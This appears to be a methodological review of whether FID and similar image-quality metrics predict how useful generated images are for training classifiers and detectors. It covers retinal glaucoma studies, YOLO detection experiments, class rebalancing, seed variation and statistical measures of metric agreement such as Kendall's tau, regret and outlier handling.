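Wu and colleagues also tested six alternatives to FID. Three were Fréchet distances: one with a cleaner resizing method, one with CLIP features, and one with features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. The other three were a kernel distance with CLIP features, a likelihood-based metric with DINOv2 features, and KID.

None of the six did much better than FID. For StyleGAN3, five had the same tau as FID, and the RETFound distance had a tau of 0.64. For the diffusion models, none was significantly related to task performance.

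The metrics largely agreed with one another. Seven metrics form 21 pairs, so three generators give 63 comparisons. Wu and colleagues report a tau above 0.5 for all but one of these, and above 0.7 for 78%. They conclude that the other six metrics are unreliable too, like FID.

Six of the seven metrics ranked the ten StyleGAN3 checkpoints identically, and the seventh, RETFound, differed on only one pair. The choice of candidates made much of this agreement almost inevitable. StyleGAN3's images improve greatly over a training run, so any metric that detects the improvement will put widely spaced checkpoints in the same order. The agreement doesn't show that the metrics would rank different kinds of generator alike, and Stein and colleagues found that replacing the Inception features helped with such comparisons.

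Changing the features didn't fix this reversal in the StyleGAN3 result. Better features wouldn't help if the reversal came from how the generated images were used in training.

### How much the diffusion results show

A non-significant result from seven settings, some of which barely differed from each other, can't establish Wu and colleagues' claim that for diffusion models the metrics "fail to capture downstream performance".

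Medfusion's FID was 68.9 with 75 steps, 67.8 with 150 and 68.0 with 250, a range of about 1.7%. Dufour and colleagues found that drawing new images from the same network changes FID by about 0.4%, but they scored 50,000 images at a time. Wu and colleagues scored 6,000 against 654 real glaucoma photographs, so the random variation was probably larger. It seems fairer to treat these three settings as tied than to test whether FID ranks them correctly.

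The published tables can be used to check how much the ties matter (the calculation is the writer's own). For Medfusion, the seven metrics disagree only about the order of the last three settings. The CLIP and RETFound distances put those three in opposite orders, so together they order three of the six comparisons correctly. Their tau values imply 14 and 13 correct pairs respectively, or 27 in total. Subtracting those three leaves 24, so each metric correctly orders 12 of the 18 pairs on which all the metrics agree. FID therefore also orders 12 of those 18 correctly. Counting only those pairs changes its tau from −0.24 to −0.33, so the relation is a little stronger without the ties but still weak.

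Medfusion's settings also covered only the poor end of the model's performance. *A multimodal comparison of latent denoising diffusion probabilistic models* (2023), which introduced Medfusion, reported an FID of 11.63 on the same collection of photographs, better than StyleGAN3's 20.43. In Wu and colleagues' study, the best Medfusion setting scored 67.8 and the best StyleGAN3 checkpoint scored 17.3. The small number of test photographs is unlikely to explain the difference, because they evaluated StyleGAN3 on the same ones. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't show whether FID can choose among good Medfusion settings.

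A more basic problem with the retinal-layer test is that Wu and colleagues had only 50 test scans, while FID needs the covariance of 2,048 features. Fifty images can differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions, so they provide no information about variation in the other 1,999. FID rose from 146.9 at 250 steps to 171.3 at 300, then fell to 138.1 at 350. It seems unlikely that image quality really got worse at 300 steps and recovered by 350. The CLIP distance fell with every increase in steps, yet its tau with the segmentation score was also −0.14, so the erratic FID scores can't be the only reason for the weak relation.

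Wu and colleagues also calculated each correlation within a single generator. They did not test whether FID could be used to choose between StyleGAN3 and Medfusion, a decision many people would want help with.

### Possible causes of the StyleGAN3 reversal

The StyleGAN3 result is much harder to dismiss because its candidates span a tenfold range of FID, and FID ranked 38 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues suggest that the images may have too little variety, include too few hard cases, or not match their labels, but they don't claim to know the cause.

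They checked the labels with a classifier trained to recognise glaucoma, which assigned the intended class to 93.2% of StyleGAN3's images and 94.1% of Medfusion's. A similar check on the generated retinal scans gave a Dice score of 77.9%. Even a small error rate matters with this many generated images, since 6.8% of 75,921 is about 5,200, nearly twice the number of real glaucoma photographs. Some of those may be the classifier's own mistakes, though. Labels could explain the reversal only if they became less accurate as FID improved, and a single figure for StyleGAN3 can't show whether they did.

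Low variety faces a similar objection. *A multimodal comparison of latent denoising diffusion probabilistic models* estimated that StyleGAN3 covered much less of the variety in these photographs than Medfusion did, with a recall of 0.19 against 0.40. This makes low variety plausible for StyleGAN3 in general, but it doesn't show that the later checkpoints had less variety than the early ones. If they did, their FID should have been worse, though hard cases could be missing without much effect on FID if they are rare.

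Copying is another possibility, though not one of the three they suggest. Wallace and colleagues suspected it in their GANs with the lowest FID, and StyleGAN3 was trained on only 2,616 photographs.

### Class rebalancing as a rival explanation

Adding the generated images also raised the share of glaucoma images in the training set from about 3% to 50%, while the share in the test set stayed at about 3%. Every StyleGAN3 checkpoint supplied the same number of images, so rebalancing alone can't explain why some checkpoints did better than others. But the effect of rebalancing on the classifier may depend on how realistic the images are.

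Suppose the generated images look exactly like real glaucoma photographs. The classifier then trains on as many photographs with glaucoma as without it, when the true ratio is 1 to 30, so it will tend to overestimate the odds of glaucoma by a factor of 30. With the usual 50% cut-off, it will flag any photograph whose true chance of glaucoma is above about 3%.

If the images are obviously fake, they may not change what the classifier predicts for real photographs. This may have happened with the conditional GAN's satellite images. Better images would affect those predictions more, but part of the effect would be more false alarms.

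This can lower F1 even when the classifier finds more glaucoma. The test set has 654 photographs with glaucoma and 19,635 without. A classifier that finds 60% of the glaucoma cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other photographs has an F1 of 0.63. If it instead finds 90% but wrongly flags 5%, its F1 is 0.53. These rates are invented, but they show how F1 could fall as the generator improves.

In *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) give theoretical support for separating the two effects. They split the effect of adding generated examples of a rare class into a change in class weights and an error from generated examples that don't match real ones. They prove that if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the best possible ranking of cases, adding such examples can't improve on that ranking, though it may help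 the classifier learn it from limited data. If the classifier is too restrictive, changing the class weights can improve the ranking, while moving the cut-off can't because it doesn't change the order of the cases.

Added images can help a rare class without being realistic. Zada, Benou and Irani (2021), in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, added images of random noise to rare classes and improved accuracy on several unbalanced datasets. An entry in the 2022 ML Reproducibility Challenge, *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, reproduced the main findings. But the method needed a special layer that normalised noise and real images separately. With standard batch normalisation, which rescales a batch of images using their shared statistics, adding noise lowered accuracy. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, so very poor generated images might lower its accuracy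 too.

Other results suggest that rebalancing matters less, or at least that it doesn't require generated images. On photographs of weld defects, *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) found little difference in accuracy between generating images of rare classes, repeating real ones, and giving errors on rare classes more weight. *Is Synthetic Image Augmentation Useful for Imbalanced Classification Problems?* (2025) added 7,667 generated images of atypical dividing cells to make two classes roughly equal in size, and found no consistent gain. One classifier became slightly better at leaving normal cells unflagged, though rebalancing should have made it worse at this.

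Rebalancing might also explain part of the contrast with Wallace and colleagues, whose GANs with the worst FID hardly improved segmentation. They added at most about one generated scan per real one and didn't make a rare class half of the training set. They also used a different task and compared GANs trained with different settings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

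The most direct test of the rebalancing explanation would be to repeat the StyleGAN3 comparison without changing the class proportions. This would require a second generator for photographs without glaucoma, so that both kinds of image could be added in the original ratio of 1 to 30. If the StyleGAN3 reversal then disappeared, the change in balance would be the likely cause. Kumarasinghe and colleagues kept the real class proportions in every training set they compared, so class balance can't explain the differences they found between metrics.

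Wu and colleagues could run an easier check without generating new images. They could score the classifiers they already trained by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random glaucoma photograph above a random one without glaucoma. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common glaucoma is. They could also choose the best cut-off for each classifier on separate validation photographs before calculating F1. If checkpoints with a better FID then led to higher scores, the original reversal would mostly reflect false alarms. If they still led to lower scores, something would have to be making the classifiers rank cases worse.

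Training a classifier with repeated real glaucoma photographs in place of generated ones would show how much the worst checkpoints' images helped beyond balancing the classes. If this classifier performed as well as the ones trained with those images, the images probably helped only by balancing the classes.

Testing the remaining explanations requires measurements at each checkpoint. Recall would show whether variety fell as FID improved, and the distance from each generated image to its nearest training photograph would show whether copying increased. To test the labels, the researchers could discard generated images that the glaucoma classifier rejects, keep the same number from every checkpoint, and retrain. But filtering might remove hard cases of glaucoma, since the classifier is most likely to reject those. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for the real glaucoma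 photographs that a classifier trained only on real images gets wrong.

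## Choosing the dataset, the amount of generated data and the training method

The glaucoma result may have depended on class balance, which is unrelated to FID. Other choices that seem routine can also create or hide a relation between FID and usefulness. These include the dataset, the number of generated images, how they are labelled, and whether the task model is trained from scratch.

Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, varied the dataset, the amount and the starting point in one experiment on object detection. Their detector was YOLOv11, which finds all the objects in an image in a single pass. They used three datasets with one kind of object in each:

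| Dataset | Images | Objects per image | Share of objects that are small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in city streets | 2,195 | 5.1 | 68% |
| Traffic signs | 2,568 | 3.0 | 9% |
| Potted plants, from COCO | 2,568 | 1.8 | 37% |

A small object here is one whose box covers less than 1% of the image. About 70% of each dataset went into training, and the rest formed validation and test sets of real images only.

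Six generators, including GANs, diffusion models and a hybrid of the two, each produced 3,000 images per dataset. Marian and colleagues added these to the real training images at seven augmentation ratios from 10% to 150%, giving 42 combinations of generator and ratio. For each combination, they trained YOLOv11 twice, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on COCO.

They scored each detector by mean average precision (mAP), the type of score Adamkiewicz and colleagues used, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than a threshold, and the score averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

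### Where the boxes come from

Training a detector requires bounding boxes, which most generators don't supply. Marian and colleagues first trained a YOLOv11 detector on COCO and then on the dataset's real images. They ran it on every generated picture, and it proposed boxes wherever its confidence was at least 0.25. A person then deleted false boxes, corrected inaccurate ones and added missing ones. Pictures without the target object were discarded.

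This careful work can still bias the comparison. The detector that proposes the labels learned from real images, so it will probably do worse on odd-looking ones. If the person checking the labels misses some of its mistakes, generators with a poor FID will also have poor labels, and FID will seem to predict performance partly because of the labels. Cleaning can also have the opposite effect. If a generator often fails to draw a plant, removing those failures leaves better training data than its raw output.

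Labels can matter as much as the generator. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) trained detectors on real photographs, using boxes that other detectors had proposed. When one of those other detectors proposed the boxes, keeping every box above a confidence of 0.2 gave an mAP of 0.715 at the lenient 50% overlap threshold, while keeping only those above 0.8 gave 0.612 on the same photographs. A cut-off of 0.5 produced the labels that best matched human ones but gave an mAP of 0.681, so the most accurate labels weren't the best for training.

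FID can't detect missing labels. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026) reports an experiment that kept the same 30,000 generated images but progressively removed the labels for the rarest classes. The detector's mAP fell from 0.325 with labels for all 80 classes to 0.031 with labels for only ten, while FID stayed at 11.81.

Some methods avoid labelling by specifying where the generator should put each object and using that specification as the label. This works only if the generated image matches the specification. *TOGBench* (2026) found that the main failures in generating tiny objects for aerial images were missing objects and objects of the wrong class.

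*Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (Vincent and De Schutter, 2026) used this approach to insert litter into real underwater pictures from five places. Stable Diffusion redrew only the chosen box, and its pictures had the lowest FID in all five places but never improved detection. DALL-E redrew more of the scene, and its pictures had the highest FID in all five but improved detection in four. Vincent and De Schutter explain that FID mostly measured the background, which Stable Diffusion had left unchanged. This is a convincing criticism of FID for pictures with small objects.

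But the size of the failure suggests that poor images weren't the only problem. Detectors trained on the Stable Diffusion images plus a quarter of the real ones scored below 0.002 at the 50% threshold, compared with 0.06 to 0.46 for detectors trained on all the real images. Pasting in cut-outs of real litter worked almost as badly. Vincent and De Schutter blame unrealistic objects that were often too large. The labels may also have contributed, because they covered only the inserted objects. If the background pictures already contained litter, the detector would have learned to ignore it. This may have affected the DALL-E images less, because DALL-E painted over some of the background.

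### Headroom

In Marian and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of generated images depended heavily on the dataset and the starting point. The table compares training on real images alone with the best of the 42 combinations.

| Dataset | Starting weights | mAP, real only | Best mAP with generated images | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plants | Random | 0.1599 | 0.2088 | 30.6% |
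| Pedestrians | Random | 0.4562 | 0.4910 | 7.6% |
| Traffic signs | Random | 0.9297 | 0.9434 | 1.5% |
| Pedestrians | Pretrained | 0.6430 | 0.6516 | 1.3% |
| Potted plants | Pretrained | 0.4919 | 0.4980 | 1.2% |
| Traffic signs | Pretrained | 0.9949 | 0.9949 | 0.0% |

The pretrained traffic-sign detector had almost no headroom, which is the room for improvement left after training on real data alone. Even perfect generated images could have raised its performance by only 0.0051, so a good generator and a mediocre one would produce nearly the same result. A researcher who used only this dataset would find no relation between FID and performance, even if FID were a flawless metric.

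*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and near its ceiling, and stagnant when they are indistinguishable but well below it. The pretrained pedestrian detector is closer to stagnation, because its mAP was only 0.64 and generated images hardly changed it. The distance to a perfect score is therefore a poor measure of the room for improvement, since some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix with more training images.

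A better way to measure headroom is to add real images and see how much performance improves. On COCO, Nam and colleagues' detector reached an mAP of 0.246 with 10,000 real images. The official version of the same detector, trained on the full set of about 118,000 images, reaches 0.500. The training procedures differed, but a gap that large means more data could help a lot.

In two other detection studies, generated images reduced performance on the dataset where real images alone had done best. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (Félix, Dehban and Ventura, 2026) started from 200 real images on each of six datasets. Adding generated images lowered mAP from 44.8% to 42.0% on road traffic but raised it from 21.4% to 31.6% on brain scans. With DALL-E images, Vincent and De Schutter saw performance fall in only one place, which also had the highest starting score. However,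 their mixed training set contained only a quarter of the real images, so a detector that did well on real images could lose more performance.

### Pretraining and the order of training

Pretraining left much less room for generated images to improve the detector. It raised the potted-plant score from 0.16 to 0.49 before any generated image was added to the training set, a gain nearly seven times the largest one from generated images. Someone who plans to use a pretrained detector should test generators with one, even if the differences between generators then become too small to rank them, because gains measured on a detector trained from scratch are a poor guide to the gains they would get.

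The potted-plant comparison may also suffer from data leakage, because its photographs came from COCO and the detector was pretrained on COCO. COCO has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images, according to the catalogue Dataset Ninja, so the detector had probably already been trained on most of the potted-plant test photographs. If so, its starting score is too high, and the generated images had less room to improve it.

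A model can also be trained on generated images first and then on real ones, instead of on both together. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) got better results by training on 565,000 generated chest X-rays and then on 66,000 real ones than by mixing them. Training on real images last may correct some of what the model learned from a generator's faults, so a ranking of generators from mixed training might not hold for two-stage training.

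The choice of detector may matter less. Nam and colleagues trained three other detectors on the same generated sets, including one with a very different architecture, and FID's rank correlation with mAP stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. But they trained all of them from scratch, so their results don't cover pretrained detectors.

### Gains that disappear with another seed

Marian and colleagues trained the whole grid with a single random seed. They then repeated three of the comparisons with three seeds each:

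| Comparison | Gain in the single run | Gain over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Potted plants, pretrained | +0.0061 | −0.0080 ± 0.0151 |
| Pedestrians, pretrained | +0.0086 | 0.0000 ± 0.0110 |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | +0.0137 | +0.0131 ± 0.0009 |

Both gains with pretraining disappeared, which is unsurprising because each was the best of 42 results on the test set. If 42 runs differ only by luck, the best will average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. For pretrained pedestrian detectors with generated images, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.0085, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 0.019, more than twice the reported gain.

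The gain on the traffic-sign dataset was still detectable, although performance was already close to its maximum, because results varied so little between seeds. Ranking generators requires differences between them that are large compared with seed variation. A dataset near its ceiling can occasionally provide such differences, but the traffic-sign dataset did not when pretraining was used.

Marian and colleagues didn't repeat the runs that gave the two largest gains, 0.049 on potted plants and 0.035 on pedestrians when training from scratch. Both gains are several times the variation between seeds measured elsewhere, so they are probably real. The order of the six generators is less certain, because neighbours in the ranking may differ by much less.

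When real data are scarce, generated data have more room to improve the results, but the results are also noisier. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), the scores of detectors trained on 16 real images had a standard deviation of 0.024 across ten seeds, and 0.041 on test images of an unfamiliar kind. On one of Félix and colleagues' datasets, the score from real images alone was 18.6% with a standard deviation of 16.6 points, so three seeds are too few to rank anything on that dataset.

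### How the amount can imitate a relation

Adding more generated images can change both FID and the task score. FID is biased by sample size, so it falls as the number of images grows, even if the generator stays the same. If a larger training set also makes a better detector, FID and performance improve together although the images are no better. Measuring FID on the mixture of real and generated images, as the satellite study did, can produce the opposite error, because adding useful images then raises FID.

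An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two generators, A and B, each supply images at three ratios.

| Ratio | FID of A | mAP with A | FID of B | mAP with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 0.42 | 58 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 50 | 0.44 | 48 | 0.43 |
| 150% | 40 | 0.46 | 38 | 0.45 |

Over the six pairs of FID and mAP values, the correlation is −0.91, close to the −1 of perfect agreement. But at every ratio, B has the better FID and A gives the detector a higher mAP, so someone using FID to choose a generator would choose the wrong one each time.

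Marian and colleagues correct for the amount separately for each dataset and starting point. Write a for the augmentation ratio and M for the metric. The correction has four steps:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts mAP from the ratio: mAP = α + βa + ε. The leftover ε is how far a run did better or worse than the line predicts for its ratio.
2. Fit another line that predicts the metric from the ratio: M = γ + δa + η, where η is the leftover.
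3. Discard the two lines and keep the leftovers.
4. Calculate Spearman's rho between ε and η.

In the invented example, A's leftovers are +1 for FID and +0.005 for mAP at every ratio, and B's are −1 and −0.005. The correlation between the FID and mAP leftovers is therefore +1. Because a lower FID and a higher mAP are better, the correction shows that FID ranks A and B in the wrong order at every ratio.

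In the real experiment, the amount of generated data probably had little effect on FID. Marian and colleagues always computed FID on the same number of images (153 for pedestrians and 179 for the other datasets) and averaged it over five draws, which removes the main way the amount could change the score. Correcting for the amount therefore mostly removes variation in mAP that no metric could have explained, which should make real relations easier to see. This fits the results for models trained from scratch, where no metric had a significant correlation before the correction and a few did afterwards. The paper's abstract stresses the opposite effect, that relations weaken once the amount is controlled for.

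### Checks at a fixed ratio

A straight line only roughly describes how performance changes with the amount of generated data. In *Deep Learning-Based Tracking and Lineage Reconstruction of Ligament Breakup* (2026), which detected droplets and threads of liquid, adding 250 generated images to 250 real ones raised F1 from 0.770 to 0.858, but with 1,000 generated images it fell to 0.849. Félix and colleagues tried adding 50, 100 and 200 images, and the best amount differed between datasets.

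Marian and colleagues therefore also compared the six generators at one ratio at a time (25%, 50% and 100%). This requires no line, because the amount of generated data is the same for every generator. However, it leaves only six points per comparison, so a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. In another check, they used all the ratios but let each ratio have its own average mAP, then tested whether the metric explained any of the remaining variation.

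These checks showed that some metrics' relation to mAP changed direction with the dataset or the amount of generated data. One metric compared the share of small or overlapping objects in the real and generated images. A closer match went with higher mAP on potted plants (p = 0.001) but lower mAP on pedestrians (p = 0.028). On potted plants with pretraining, another metric, meant to detect overfitting by the generator, had a rank correlation with mAP of −0.77 at a ratio of 25% and +0.77 at 50%. A researcher who tried only one of those ratios could have reported a fairly strong relation in either direction.

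The p-values are also too low, because the 42 runs for each dataset come from only six generators and so provide much less independent evidence than runs from 42 separate generators would. Marian and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to the generators and datasets they tested.

### Correcting for many metrics

Marian and colleagues computed 13 metrics with Inception-v3 features, the same 13 with DINOv2 features, and five more from the boxes. Across three datasets, that makes about 93 tests for each starting point. Even if every metric were worthless, four or five of those tests would give p-values below the usual 5% threshold by chance.

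They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to deal with this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/93, the next with 2 × 0.05/93, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit, and accepts that result and every one before it. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should be false. This guarantee requires valid p-values, however, and these may not be valid because the same six generators were used repeatedly.

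Among the detectors trained from scratch, a few correlations passed. After correcting for the amount of generated data, a lower kernel distance with Inception features (essentially KID) went with higher mAP on potted plants (rho = −0.47). FID and similar distances correlated moderately with mAP in the right direction on potted plants and pedestrians, but the correlations were weaker and sometimes reversed on traffic signs.

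With pretraining, only one relation passed, between a DINOv2-based measure of overfitting and mAP on traffic signs (rho = −0.52). Generated images could hardly improve these detectors, so even a real relation would be of no practical use. No metric predicted performance across all three datasets and both starting points.

### Too few images to test FID fairly

Using 153 or 179 images made the scores comparable across ratios but put FID at a severe disadvantage. Nam and colleagues measured how much sample size can matter. They produced 18 sets of 10,000 images with one generator, varying its checkpoint, guidance and number of steps. All sets followed the same layouts, so the labels and the amount of data were constant. They trained a detector on each set alone, then recomputed the metrics on random subsets of the images. The table gives each metric's Spearman's rho with mAP, with the sign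 flipped so that 1 means perfect agreement.

| Generated images scored | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.23 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

FID ranked the sets slightly worse than chance with 250 images, but better than KID did with 10,000. Both metrics use the same Inception features, so the difference at small sizes comes from how they turn features into a score. KID's success on potted plants may therefore mean only that it works better with 179 images. Averaging over five draws, as Marian and colleagues did, reduces random error but not bias.

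Nam and colleagues' 18 sets were much easier to rank than those in the other experiment, so their result doesn't show that FID would have worked there with more images. All six sets with the lowest guidance trained better detectors than all six with the middle value, which beat all six with the highest. A score based only on the guidance value would have had a rho of 0.94. FID's 0.88 is good evidence that it can help to tune guidance for one generator, as the BigGAN-deep and Imagen results also suggested, but little evidence that it can help to choose between generators.

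### Pooling several datasets

Datasets differ in difficulty and in how well generators imitate them, so combining their results can create a misleading correlation between FID and downstream performance. If one dataset has a low FID and a high mAP, and another has the reverse, FID will appear to predict performance even if it ranks the generators within each dataset at random.

Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025), in *SDQM*, pooled training sets from three collections of simulated images before fitting a combined metric. Its Pearson correlation with detection performance was 0.87, compared with at most 0.59 for the single metrics they tested. The correlation may be high partly because the metric distinguishes between the collections. Spearman's rho was only 0.68, and neither coefficient measures how well the metric ranks sets within one collection.

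Félix and colleagues avoided this by subtracting each dataset's average from its metric values and its gains before calculating the correlation. For FID the correlation was 0.12, close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction. But all 18 points came from one image generator, and within a dataset they differed only in whether the generator supplied 50, 100 or 200 images. FID falls over that range simply because there are more images. The test therefore measured whether FID tracks the effect of the number of images, and a low correlation on that test isn't evidence that FID can't rank generators.

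### Choosing a generator by its score

A user needs to pick one generator, which a correlation over the whole ranking doesn't directly test. Marian and colleagues therefore used each metric to choose among the six generators at ratios of 25%, 50% and 100%. They recorded whether the choice was the best generator and how far its mAP fell below the best one's, a difference called regret. For each dataset and starting point, they report the metric with the lowest average regret.

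| Dataset | Starting weights | Metric with the lowest regret | Best generator found | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plants | Random | Kernel distance, Inception | 3 of 3 | 0.0000 |
| Pedestrians | Random | Overfitting measure, Inception | 0 of 3 | 0.0028 |
| Traffic signs | Random | Share of images that aren't copies, Inception | 1 of 3 | 0.0079 |
| Potted plants | Pretrained | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 1 of 3 | 0.0052 |
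| Pedestrians | Pretrained | Overfitting measure, Inception | 1 of 3 | 0.0045 |
| Traffic signs | Pretrained | Overfitting measure, DINOv2 | 1 of 3 | 0.0001 |

The kernel distance's three successes on potted plants are weaker evidence than three independent successes, because the metric hardly depends on the ratio and so probably ranked the same generator first each time. If that generator was also the best at all three ratios, the three successes amount to one correct choice out of six. The kernel distance's average Kendall's tau was 0.42, so it put about 13 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order.

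When training from scratch on the pedestrian dataset, even the best metric never ranked the best generator first, but relying on it reduced downstream performance by only 0.0028. The best combination of generator and ratio on that dataset gained 0.0348 over real images alone, so choosing the wrong one of the leading generators mattered far less than adding generated images. A useful comparison would be the average reduction from picking a generator at random.

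The larger problem is that Marian and colleagues tested the metrics on data that had helped to select them. They shortlisted metrics that had shown a strong or significant relation with mAP in the same experiment, then reported the best one separately for each dataset. They call the shortlist "non-cherry-picked" because it followed a fixed rule. The rule prevents arbitrary choices, but a metric could still qualify by luck and then do well in the selection test by the same luck. They rightly describe the results as exploratory. A fairer test would choose the metric on two of the datasets and try it on the third.

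### A procedure for setting up the test

Most of these problems are avoidable if the researcher makes the choices in the right order:

1. Choose at least three datasets from different domains, with different numbers and sizes of objects. Analyse each one separately before combining any results.
2. Measure headroom on each dataset by training on half of the real images and then on all of them, with several seeds and the starting weights that users will have. If the extra real images improve the score by no more than the seed variation, replace the dataset or use fewer real images.
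3. Set aside validation and test sets made up only of real images, and check that neither the generators nor any pretrained weights have learned from them. Use the validation set to choose checkpoints and ratios, and the test set only once.
4. Add the same number of images from every generator, at two or three ratios. Compute FID on thousands of images from each generator even if only a few hundred go into training, and use the same number for all of them.
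5. Label every generator's images in the same way, with a person who doesn't know which generator made them. Record how many boxes that person corrects and how many images they reject for each generator.
6. Before training on any generated images, write down the metrics, the ratios, the number of seeds and the measure of agreement. If a new metric looks promising afterwards, test it on a dataset that played no part in finding it.

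## Measuring agreement when the reference is noisy

Researchers need to choose a measure of agreement before training starts, because different measures can lead to opposite verdicts on the same results. Four are useful for testing FID:

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Linear (Pearson) correlation | How well does a straight line predict task performance from FID? |
| Rank correlation | How similar are the two rankings? |
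| Share of pairs ordered correctly | Given two of the generators, how often does FID prefer the better one? |
| Regret | How much performance does a user lose by taking the generator with the best FID? |

Kendall's tau and the share of correctly ordered pairs carry the same information. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, show that without ties the share is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. Here and below, a positive tau means agreement. The share is easier to interpret, but both measures count swapping two nearly equal generators the same as swapping a good one and a useless one.

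Pearson (linear) correlation takes the size of differences into account, but a single extreme generator can dominate it. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares automatic metrics with human ratings every year, has changed its measure of agreement for both reasons. According to Thompson and colleagues, it used Spearman's rho until 2013, switched to Pearson correlation because rho ignored the size of differences, and switched to the share of correct pairs in 2021, partly because outliers distorted the Pearson figures.

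### Regret

Write Aᵢ for the task performance of generator i, and let k be the generator with the lowest FID. Then

regret = maxᵢ Aᵢ − Aₖ

An invented example shows how far regret and correlation can diverge. Three generators supply training images for two different tasks:

| Generator | FID | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| B | 10 | 75.3% | 70.0% |
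| C | 30 | 75.2% | 40.0% |

On task 1, FID orders only one of the three pairs correctly, and its linear correlation with accuracy is +0.27, where −1 would be perfect agreement. But someone who picks A because FID ranks it best loses only 0.3 points of accuracy. On task 2, FID orders two of the three pairs correctly and the correlation is −0.91, but someone who picks A loses ten points.

Regret should be reported with a baseline, such as the average loss from choosing at random. On task 1 that loss is 0.13 points, so FID does worse than chance, though the difference hardly matters. On task 2 it is 13.3 points, so FID helps despite its large regret.

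Random variation between training runs also inflates regret. Suppose seven generators are equally good and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run each, the highest score will be about 0.7 points above the average, so even a perfect metric will appear to have a regret of about 0.7 points. To avoid this, researchers can use one group of runs to find the best generator and a fresh group to measure how far FID's choice falls below it.

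### Outliers

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that outliers can greatly inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. Across 22 English–German translation systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but this fell to −0.01 when the two most extreme systems were removed. The correlation for BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

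They recommend a rule for finding outliers that the outliers themselves can't easily distort:

1. Find the median human rating and each system's distance from it.
2. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation.
3. Set aside any system more than 2.5 times that far from the median.

In a test of FID, downstream accuracy replaces the human rating. The rule ignores FID scores because a generator with ordinary accuracy and a terrible FID is evidence that FID is wrong. It would therefore keep BigGAN-deep at truncation 2.0, the setting that reduced the correlation to nearly zero in the original ImageNet test.

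Researchers should report the correlation both with and without outliers, because reporting only the correlation without them can hide a serious mistake by the metric. On English–Russian, YiSi-2's correlation rose from −0.77 to 0.13 when Mathur and colleagues removed one poor system that the metric had rated very highly.

### How little a few generators can establish

Seven generators can come in 5,040 possible orders. If FID had nothing to do with accuracy, every order would be equally likely. Only 76 of them put three or fewer of the 21 pairs in the wrong order, and another 76 are equally extreme in the opposite direction, so a result at least that extreme has a probability of 3.0%. Allowing a fourth wrong pair raises this to 6.9%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The same reasoning gives the thresholds for other numbers of generators, for a two-sided test without ties:

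| Generators | Pairs | Smallest significant tau | Pairs FID must order correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | None | Even 6 is not enough |
| 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.71 | 18 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.51 | 34 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.33 | 126 |

A useful metric will often miss these thresholds. If FID and accuracy both follow bell curves and have a true correlation of −0.8, tau will average 0.59. That is a strong relation, but with seven generators a tau of 0.59 is not significant. A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that the two are unrelated. This applies to the retinal results for diffusion models, which came from seven settings each.

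Correlations among very few systems are also unstable. When Mathur and colleagues compared German–English systems four at a time, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 for the top four, which include three of the same systems. They conclude that the 10 to 15 systems usually available for a language pair are too few to show whether metrics become less reliable among the best systems. A correlation computed only on the best few generators has the same weakness, and regret is more informative for that group.

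WMT has since had more systems. The language pairs used in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) had 12 to 15 systems in 2023 and 21 to 26 in 2024. Few tests of FID have that many independent generators.

### Putting an interval around the correlation

An interval shows this uncertainty better than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". A quick approximation for Kendall's tau with n generators is

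tanh(artanh τ ± 1.96 × 0.661/√(n − 4))

For a tau of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.86 with seven generators, and from 0.26 to 0.68 with 25. With only seven, FID could be ranking generators slightly worse than chance or very well.

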